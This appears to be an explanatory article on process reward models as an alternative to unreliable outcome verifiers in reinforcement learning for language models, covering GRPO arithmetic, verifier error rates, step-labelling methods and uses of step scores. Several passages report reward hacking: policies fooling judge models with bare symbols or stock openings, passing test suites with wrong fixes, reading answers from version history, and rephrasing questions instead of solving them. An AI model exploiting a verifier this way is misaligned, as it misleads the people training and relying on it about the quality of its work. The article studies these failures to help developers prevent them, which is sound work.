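# Process reward models when outcome verifiers are unreliable

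## How outcome rewards work and how verifiers fail

An outcome verifier is a program or model that judges only the final result of a language model's work, for instance by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against tests. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step toward that result, such as a line of a solution or an action by a software agent. Most open reasoning models were trained with outcome verifiers, because automatic checks need few resources and no human reader. When the verifier is unreliable, developers can repair it, replace it with step scores, use step scores only where it gives no signal, or drop the reward and train on selected demonstrations. The right choice depends on how the verifier fails and how its wrong verdicts affect the training algorithm.

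### From a verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. The model in training is the policy, and one complete response sampled from it is a rollout. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same prompt. One round goes as follows:

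1. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward r_i, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout did than its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

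GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that this type of update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely by the advantage, a number for how good the output was. With an outcome verifier, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a false step in a successful solution gains probability along with the sound steps.

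Suppose a prompt yields eight rollouts, two of them correct, and the verifier makes no mistake. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

If the verifier accepts one of the six wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The accepted wrong answer moves from −0.58 to +1.29, the two correct answers fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and the five other wrong answers fall to −0.77. This one mistake changes the update for all eight rollouts, and a third of the upward push now goes to a wrong answer. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct answers and judges the other seven correctly, the rejected answer gets −0.38, and training makes it less likely.

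### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong result that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a right result that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong results that get through, and the false-negative rate is the share of right results that do not. A single number, J, combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) uses to analyse GRPO. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier with J = 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it carries no information. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

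Random error shrinks the training signal by exactly this factor. If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The false positives also raise the average reward of every rollout by 0.1, but GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean. If a share s of the rollouts is correct, the mean reward is the false-positive rate plus J × s. After the subtraction, the average reward is J × (1 − s) for a correct rollout and −J × s for a wrong one, compared with 1 − s and −s under a perfect verifier.

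Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this slightly. Rad and colleagues derive that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When a quarter of the rollouts are correct, the verifier above gives a gap of about 1.57, compared with 2.31 for a perfect one. The noisy verifier therefore keeps 68% of the clean signal rather than 70%.

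The calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) treat this assumption as the main dividing line in the field. Following Egashira and colleagues, they call an error random if it meets the assumption and systematic if a feature of the response triggers it, such as a certain word or the answer's layout. Unlike random errors, systematic errors have triggers that a policy can discover and then seek out or avoid.

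### Five kinds of unreliability

People who call a verifier unreliable may mean that it is randomly noisy, can be exploited, gives no signal, doesn't check how the answer was reached, or doesn't exist. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

A *randomly noisy* verifier makes errors that follow no pattern the policy could learn. For example, a test suite sometimes times out on a busy server and so fails a correct program. Such noise mostly slows training. A wrong entry in an answer key is not strictly random, since it affects the same question every time, but the policy has no general way to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that systematic errors act much like noise when the policy cannot turn them into reward.

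An *exploitable* verifier has false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, some judge models approve a response containing only a colon. A policy that samples this response earns full reward without attempting the problem, and GRPO then makes the response more likely. This leads to reward hacking, where the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

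The false-positive rate alone is not enough to predict whether this will happen. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this by training a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right product and exactly one wrong number per problem. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were false positives. When each problem had its own accepted error, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

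This happens because all prompts share one set of parameters, so rewarding a mistake on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The final share averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and five runs ended below the starting share. With a learning rate three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. A toy model cannot establish how large the effect is in a real model, but it shows why an auditor should look for mistakes that are rewarded across many prompts before counting errors.

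Exploitation is also hard to notice from within a training run. If 50% of rollouts pass at first and a tenth of those are wrong, and later 80% pass and half of those are wrong, the reward rises by 30 points while the share of correct rollouts falls from 45% to 40%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitor can detect the accepted errors from the training record alone. The record contains only prompts, rollouts, verdicts and quantities computed from them, all of which would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting the errors requires information about correctness from another source, such as the audits of individual answers that Moya and colleagues use. A PRM could fill this role only if it provides information about correctness that the verifier does not.

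A *silent* verifier gives every rollout in a group the same reward. Each reward then equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches the policy nothing, even if all the verdicts are right. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 0.66, so when the policy solves a prompt one time in twenty, about two out of three groups provide no learning signal.

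Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the average success rate understates the problem. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5. The formula then predicts that fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be silent, but all of them are. Real policies come closer to this extreme than one might expect. In one run on grade-school mathematics with groups of four, Nie and colleagues found that 69% of 800 logged groups were silent. All four answers were wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%. Some of the failed attempts may have come much closer to a solution than others, but an outcome verifier gives them all the same reward.

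A verifier is *blind* when it accepts a correct answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. A solution that correctly guesses a general rule from three small cases gets the same reward as a proof. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Of the 117 correct answers, 49.6% rested on sound reasoning. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

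More recent models do better, though under a more lenient standard. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of 154 solutions with a correct answer (16%). They counted only false statements, whereas the annotators for Guo and colleagues also marked guesses and unjustified leaps as unsound. The fall from about half to 16% therefore cannot be attributed to better models alone.

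Outcome rewards ignore reasoning, and this matters most where an answer is easy to guess. Answers are hard to guess in *MATH-500*, a set of 500 competition problems that many of these studies use. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare there, as graded by a model. In the same study, models also chose the better of two responses and wrote a critique to justify the choice, a task where a random choice is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique at a rate of 26%, and a much smaller model did so at a rate of 44%. Whether these cases count as verifier errors depends on the purpose of the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is supposed to represent valid reasoning.

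Finally, the verifier may be *absent*. No answer key or test suite settles whether an essay is good or whether medical advice is complete. Developers then build a substitute, such as a judge model with a written rubric. On problems that have an answer but lack a key, they sometimes reward agreement with the policy's own majority answer. This can work well, at least early in training. In one study in the survey, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers were scattered and seldom matched the wrong majority, so they went unrewarded. With any such substitute, no independent check remains to catch its mistakes, so they necessarily become systematic.

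One verifier can have several of these faults at once. A judge model may be noisy on most answers and also exploitable through a few phrases. A test suite with gaps may also give no signal on the hardest tasks.

### How often verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi gathered published error rates for answer checkers, test suites and judge models. For some verifiers they give both rates, from which J follows:

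| Verifier | Material | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Calibration sets with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

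The rows come from studies with different models and reference standards, so they are better evidence about the direction of error than about its size. J does not capture that direction, because the language model and the reward model have similar J values even though one errs mainly by accepting wrong answers and the other by rejecting correct ones. Only the first kind of error can reward a policy for being wrong.

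Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), at least 99% of the mathematical answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86 to 93% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, they accept 35 to 58% of right answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) traced the causes by giving four checkers rewrites of reference answers that were mathematically identical by construction, so every rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Very few of the failures had mathematical causes. For one widely used configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

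Xin also found one false positive. A checker with a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, and it accepted off-by-one errors for every larger answer too. Real models do not produce these rewrites at the rates Xin used, so the audit locates faults but does not predict how much they harm training. Sometimes the answer key is wrong instead. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

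Test suites tend to accept wrong solutions because they check only the cases someone thought to write down. The survey reports that an attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The source of that figure, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), has since been revised. For the November 2026 version, Rajan compared each passing fix with the reference fix by running both, and found that on three tasks the supposed exploit was a correct fix. This lowered the rate to 22.4% of 49 tasks. A stronger attacking model then raised it to 57.8%.

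These rates were measured under deliberate attack, on tasks from only two software projects, and they count any difference in behaviour from the reference fix. Rajan also examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, all worded differently from the reference fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. That figure is probably closer to the share of passing patches that are wrong when a policy has not been instructed to cheat.

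Tests can also reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so working solutions that used a different function name failed. Because the sample consisted of hard tasks, this figure overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests accepted incomplete fixes.

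Who writes a test also matters. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi therefore argue that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it examines and who built it than on its family.

Judge models lean towards accepting answers, and their false positives are often exploitable. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All four models are now old, and the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer. The reward model in the table is an exception to the leaning towards acceptance, with 39.2% false negatives.

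Nearly all of these rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs, but the policy a verifier judges during training keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier, working without a reference answer, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and direct measurements during training are scarce. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training environments were audited before the run but still needed 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. In one public environment, the policy could read the correct solution in the project's version history.

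## How a process reward model is built and used

A PRM receives a problem, the steps written so far and one further step, and returns a score for that further step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write this as

p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t)

where q is the problem and x_t is step t. The score usually lies between 0 and 1. It depends on nothing after step t, so a PRM can score a solution that the policy has not finished, which an answer checker cannot do.

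Developers choose what counts as a step, and most cut a solution at line breaks. Luo and colleagues instead cut each solution into roughly 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of where a thought ends, and still trained a useful PRM.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and returns 20 pens. The number left is 96 − 20 = 76. A policy writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 86
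2. 86 − 10 = 76

The product in the first line is wrong, and the second line subtracts 10 pens instead of 20. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer checker gives an outcome reward of 1. If some other rollouts in the group fail, GRPO makes both lines more likely.

Whether a PRM would do better depends on what its score estimates. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from that point, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this probability, unlike the correctness of a step, depends on which model continues the solution.

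Suppose a model continues the pens solution eight times from each point, with these hypothetical results:

| Starting point | Endings with the answer 76 | Chance of success | Is the latest step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | – |
| After "12 × 8 = 86" | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | No |
| After "86 − 10 = 76" | 8 of 8 | 1 | No |

After the first line, five continuations subtract 20 and end at 66, two recompute the product, and one repeats the lucky mistake. After the second line, the model only has to state the answer, so it always succeeds. Both lines should get a low correctness score, but the second gets a perfect success score. Conversely, a correct first step on a hard problem may have almost no chance of success because the model cannot solve the rest.

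Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step correctness is the wrong target for training a policy, because the policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. This is reasonable for their goal, which is to get more correct final answers. But a developer who wants to catch correct answers reached through wrong reasoning needs to score the steps for correctness.

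### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps, and the source of the labels largely determines which of these quantities it estimates.

**Human annotation.** People can label correctness directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRM800K, the best-known dataset of such labels. Annotators read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. They saw the right final answer but no worked solution. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, so in the pens example they would have marked the first line negative and never reached the second.

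This work is expensive. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before the main phase, each annotator labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. To get more from each label, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, a similar strategy made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Choosing solutions this way also meant that annotators seldom saw ones like the pens example, which pass the answer check; only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer.

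**Monte Carlo step labels.** Sampling can replace the annotators if an answer key exists. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cuts a solution off after each step and has a second model, the completer, finish it N times. An answer check then marks each ending right or wrong. The soft label is the share of endings with the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. In the pens example, the soft labels are 0.375 and 1, but both hard labels are 1, so a PRM trained on the hard labels learns to treat both mistakes as good steps.

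Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions by sampling eight continuations per step, or 80 for a ten-step solution. They trained on hard labels, which mark a step as correct if any continuation from it reaches the correct answer. These labels become more lenient as the number of continuations grows, because a wrong step has more chances to reach the correct answer by luck. On 160 steps they labelled by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step and less accurate with more.

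Hard labels also amplify a verifier's false positives. If the answer check accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, a step whose eight continuations all reach wrong answers still has a 57% chance of a positive hard label (1 − 0.9^8), while its soft label averages 0.1. Results on which labels train the better PRM are mixed. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on their raw data, but a clear advantage for hard labels after they filtered out doubtful examples.

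Luo and colleagues reduce the computation needed for labelling with a method called OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error instead of testing every step. It samples continuations from the middle of a solution. If any reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution takes about 4 × 8 = 32 continuations instead of 16 × 8 = 128. OmegaPRM also stores and reuses continuations. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method.

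The search assumes that no continuation can recover from an error. Suppose the policy had written "12 × 8 = 86" and then "86 − 20 = 66". Three of the eight continuations from the first line still reach the correct answer, 76, so the search would mark that line as correct and the second as the error, even though the second line's subtraction is right.

Both methods label each step using only the outcome verifier's verdicts. They can show where solutions tend to go wrong, but they need an answer key, and a mistake in the key passes into the labels.

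**Judge models.** A language model can instead read each step and label it as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. For the pens solution, it only has to recompute 12 × 8. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to check the steps of 860,000 solutions. This takes one reading per solution instead of several continuations per step, but the judge's mistakes end up in the PRM's training data.

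Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the same step or both showed no error. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it performed as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter would discard the pens solution, since the judge would mark the first line wrong and the hard labels would show no error. Training data made this way therefore contains few examples of wrong reasoning behind a right answer. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released were still better than the other open PRMs they tested at finding errors in such solutions, presumably because checking a step is much the same task whether or not the final answer is right.

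Some fields offer firmer evidence for labeling steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FOVER, which takes step labels from formal verification tools, and ActPRM, which uses human labels only where the automatic signal is uncertain. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) reports that in programming, PRLCoder labels individual lines by compiling the code and running tests.

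**Implicit PRMs.** It is also possible to obtain step scores without labelling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on whole solutions that an outcome check has marked right or wrong. The method defines the reward for a response through a comparison with a reference copy of the model. For each token y_t, the reward is

r_t = β × log( π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) )

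where π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference and β is a scaling constant. Training pushes the sum of these terms up for accepted solutions and down for rejected ones. Tokens that occur mostly in accepted solutions end up with positive rewards, and the reward for a step is the sum over its tokens.

The experiments used 33,000 mathematical instructions with eight solutions each. Adding real step labels did not improve the results further. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method by Cui and colleagues, computes these token rewards for new rollouts and uses them to update the policy. It needs only outcome labels.

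An implicit PRM receives only one label for the pens solution, and that label is positive. It can learn that "12 × 8 = 86" is a bad sign only if other solutions with that line, or similar ones, usually fail. They probably do, so the method can learn to detect errors that tend to make the final answer wrong, but it can't learn to detect errors that usually leave the answer correct.

### PRMs that write a critique first

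Early PRMs were classifiers built from language models, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a number. They scored every step of a solution in a single pass. A generative PRM writes a critique of a step and then gives a verdict, usually "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" after the critique. Developers can use more computing power on harder cases by having the model write several critiques and averaging the scores.

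In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) add executable code. For the first line of the pens solution, their PRM would write a short analysis and a program that multiplies 12 by 8. A computer would then run the program and add its output, 96, to the text on which the PRM bases its verdict.

Zhao and colleagues label training steps with a variant of the Monte Carlo method that divides the chance of success after a step by the chance before it. A step counts as good if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the pens example, the first line's ratio is 0.375/0.875, or 0.43, so it gets a negative label, although its hard label was positive. The second line is a mistake, but its ratio is 1/0.375, or 2.67, so it still counts as good. They then had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write critiques and code for each step, and discarded every solution for which the model's verdicts disagreed with the labels,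 which removed 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

They tested the result on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step of a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is high only if the model does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 75.2 with one critique per step and 80.5 with eight. A model trained on the same data without critiques or code scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the critiques, since a PRM trained and run with critiques but no code scored 78.8 with eight critiques per step.

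Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed even less data. They found that reasoning models were unreliable judges without further training. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points, and many critiques ended without a usable verdict because the model looped, reached its length limit or started solving the problem itself. To train their own model, ThinkPRM, they sampled critiques from QwQ-32B-Preview and fine-tuned on 1,000 that were short enough and matched the PRM800K labels for every step. ThinkPRM was trained on about 8,000 step labels and beat classifiers trained on 712,000 by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Fine-tuning the largest version took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

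ThinkPRM takes less to train than a classifier but more compute to run. It typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check one solution, while a classifier writes none. Checking a few candidate answers this way takes little compute, but a training run may need to score hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

By December 2025, researchers were also training generative PRMs without answer keys. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares a model that judges only the final answer, one that gives a verdict on every step, and one that writes a rationale before each verdict. A PRM trained without a key could in principle be used where there is no outcome verifier.

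The distinction between PRMs and general models has become less clear. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with instructions alone, higher than any trained PRM in the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. General models have improved greatly since then. In late 2026, a strong general model with a good prompt is therefore a natural alternative to a PRM, and the main reasons to train a PRM are cost and consistency.

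### Rewarding progress

The estimated chance of success after a step depends on both the quality of the step and the quality of the partial solution before it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished solutions. In the first, one possible next step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. In the second, one possible next step raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking the two steps by the resulting chance of success puts the first step higher, even though it made success less likely.

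They therefore score the change, which they call progress:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In the pens example, the first line makes progress of 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.5, and the second makes 1 − 0.375 = +0.625.

It matters whose chance of success the formula uses. If it is the policy's own, Setlur and colleagues show, the training update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. The pens numbers suggest why. The two changes add up to +0.125, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.875, so the steps share out the outcome reward without adding to it. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress with a different model, the prover, and add it to the policy's own estimate:

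step reward = Q(policy) + α × progress(prover)

Here Q(policy) is the policy's chance of success after the step, and α sets the weight of progress.

A good prover's chance of success must differ after good and bad steps. A prover that always fails or always succeeds can't measure progress. One convenient kind of prover samples K solutions from the policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.34 and 0.76, so the gap roughly doubles. With K = 32, they are 0.97 and almost 1, so the gap nearly vanishes. This matches the experiments with a small policy, where K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. Setlur and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed improvement grows with the prover's ability to distinguish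 the policy's steps, as long as the steps that are good for the prover don't differ too much from those that are good for the policy. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

In their experiments on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, search guided by these rewards was at least 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with a sixth of the training samples. The outcome reward in these runs came from comparing the model's answers with known answers. The results therefore show that step rewards can help when the outcome signal is accurate but sparse, but not whether they help when it is wrong.

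Scoring steps by progress does not solve the pens problem either. Once a solution reaches 76, any competent prover will finish correctly, so the second line scores at least as well as a sound final step would.

### From step scores to a ranking or an update

To choose between finished solutions, a developer has to turn several step scores into one number. There are three common ways:

- The *minimum* treats a solution as being as good as its worst step.
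- The *product* estimates the probability that every step is correct, if the scores are probabilities and the errors are independent.
- The *last score* uses only the score of the final step.

Suppose a PRM for correctness scores the two steps of the pens solution 0.1 and 0.2. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.02, and either is low enough to reject the solution. A PRM that estimates the chance of success scores the same steps 0.375 and 1. The minimum and the product are both 0.375, but the last score is 1, which repeats the answer checker's result.

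Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, though no single step looks doubtful. Lightman and colleagues found little difference in practice, solving 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The source of the labels matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Scores learned from Monte Carlo labels are forecasts of success that already take the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly.

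Training needs an advantage for each step instead of one number per solution. A common method gives each step the sum of the rewards from that step onward and subtracts a baseline. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the pens problem. Two are sound and score 0.95 on both steps. The third is the flawed solution that ends in 76, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The fourth ends in 66, with scores of 0.1 and 0.3. As a simple baseline, take the average of the other three solutions at the same step:

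- The first line of the flawed solution has a sum of 0.3. The others average (1.9 + 1.9 + 0.4)/3 = 1.4, so its step advantage is −1.1.
- The flawed solution's outcome reward is 1, and the others average 2/3, so its outcome advantage is +0.33.
- The total is about −0.77, and training makes the line less likely.

The outcome reward alone would have made the same line more likely. The result depends on how the developer weights the two signals, and the flawed line would still become more likely if the weight on the step scores were small enough. PRIME combines its rewards in a similar way, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). PRIME compares each rollout with the average of the others and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. PURE replaces the sum with the minimum to limit what a policy can gain from a few steps with undeservedly high scores.

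### Selection, filtering, search and training

A PRM can serve four purposes, and each puts different demands on its scores.

In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N solutions and the PRM picks one. The policy does not change. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a PRM that scores every solution to a problem 0.2 too high still picks the same one. Most of the early evidence for PRMs comes from this setting. Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of the problems with their PRM, 72.4% with an outcome reward model and 69.6% with a majority vote. They deliberately did not train the policy with the PRM's scores.

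In *data filtering*, a developer uses the PRM to remove solutions with doubtful steps before supervised fine-tuning. The developer can be strict because rejecting a sound solution loses only one example, whereas in reinforcement learning the same mistake pushes the policy away from sound steps. The filtered dataset is also fixed, so training cannot lead the policy to new steps that the PRM wrongly accepts, although any already in the data remain.

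In *search*, the PRM guides the policy while it generates a solution. Beam search, for example, keeps a few unfinished solutions, samples several next steps for each, and retains only those with the highest scores. Progress helps here because the PRM has to compare steps from different unfinished solutions. If the PRM gives a low score to an unusual but correct opening, the search discards it and can't return to it.

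When a PRM's scores are used to train a policy, their size matters as well as their order. As the policy changes, the PRM soon has to score solutions unlike those in its own training data.

A PRM's success in one use is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on different labels in two tests. In best-of-8 selection, Monte Carlo labels gave the highest average accuracy, 65.9%, and the human labels of PRM800K gave the lowest, 64.9%. On ProcessBench the order was reversed, with F1 scores of 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels and 56.5 for human ones. The difference in best-of-8 selection is small, but the reversal makes sense because that test counts only final answers, so a PRM loses points for rejecting a solution like the pens example. For several open PRMs, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time, which suggests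 that they were largely scoring the answer.

Training a policy on a PRM's scores can also make the PRM less useful for selecting among that policy's solutions. Wang and colleagues used a PRM to choose among 256 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its choices were correct on 37.3% of competition problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. They then trained the policy with the same PRM's scores. The policy improved, but the PRM's choices were now correct on 41.1% of the problems, compared with 42.3% for the majority vote. They suspected that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

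When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance after each step, the policy learned to rephrase the question and stopped solving it. A strong prover can succeed from almost any starting point, including a restatement of the question, so restatements earned high scores.

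## The case for step-level feedback when final answers cannot be trusted

Supporters of step-level feedback first point out that a verifier that checks only the final answer rewards bad reasoning whenever the answer is right. Many tasks also have no answer to check, or none yet. A proof does not end in a number that a program can compare with an answer key, and the result of a thirty-year forecast will not be known for decades. In such cases, a step is often easier to judge than the result. A reader who cannot prove a theorem may still be able to find the line where an attempted proof goes wrong.

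In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the rule of thumb that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, while process feedback, which judges how a result was reached, suits most other tasks.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems that a system answers wrongly, and trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems where human raters found a wrong step in the written solution.

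At one extreme, a policy was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. At the other, a policy learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process feedback because the training covers every step. The researchers also trained two reward models to help choose among 96 solutions at test time. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The process reward model learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

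| Training of the policy | Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement of right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement of right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
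| Imitation, then reinforcement with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two policies differ by about one point in final-answer error, but the one trained on answers alone has a much higher trace error. In an example the researchers chose because it was bad, this policy was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It reached the right total, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". However, outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while imitation needed hundreds.

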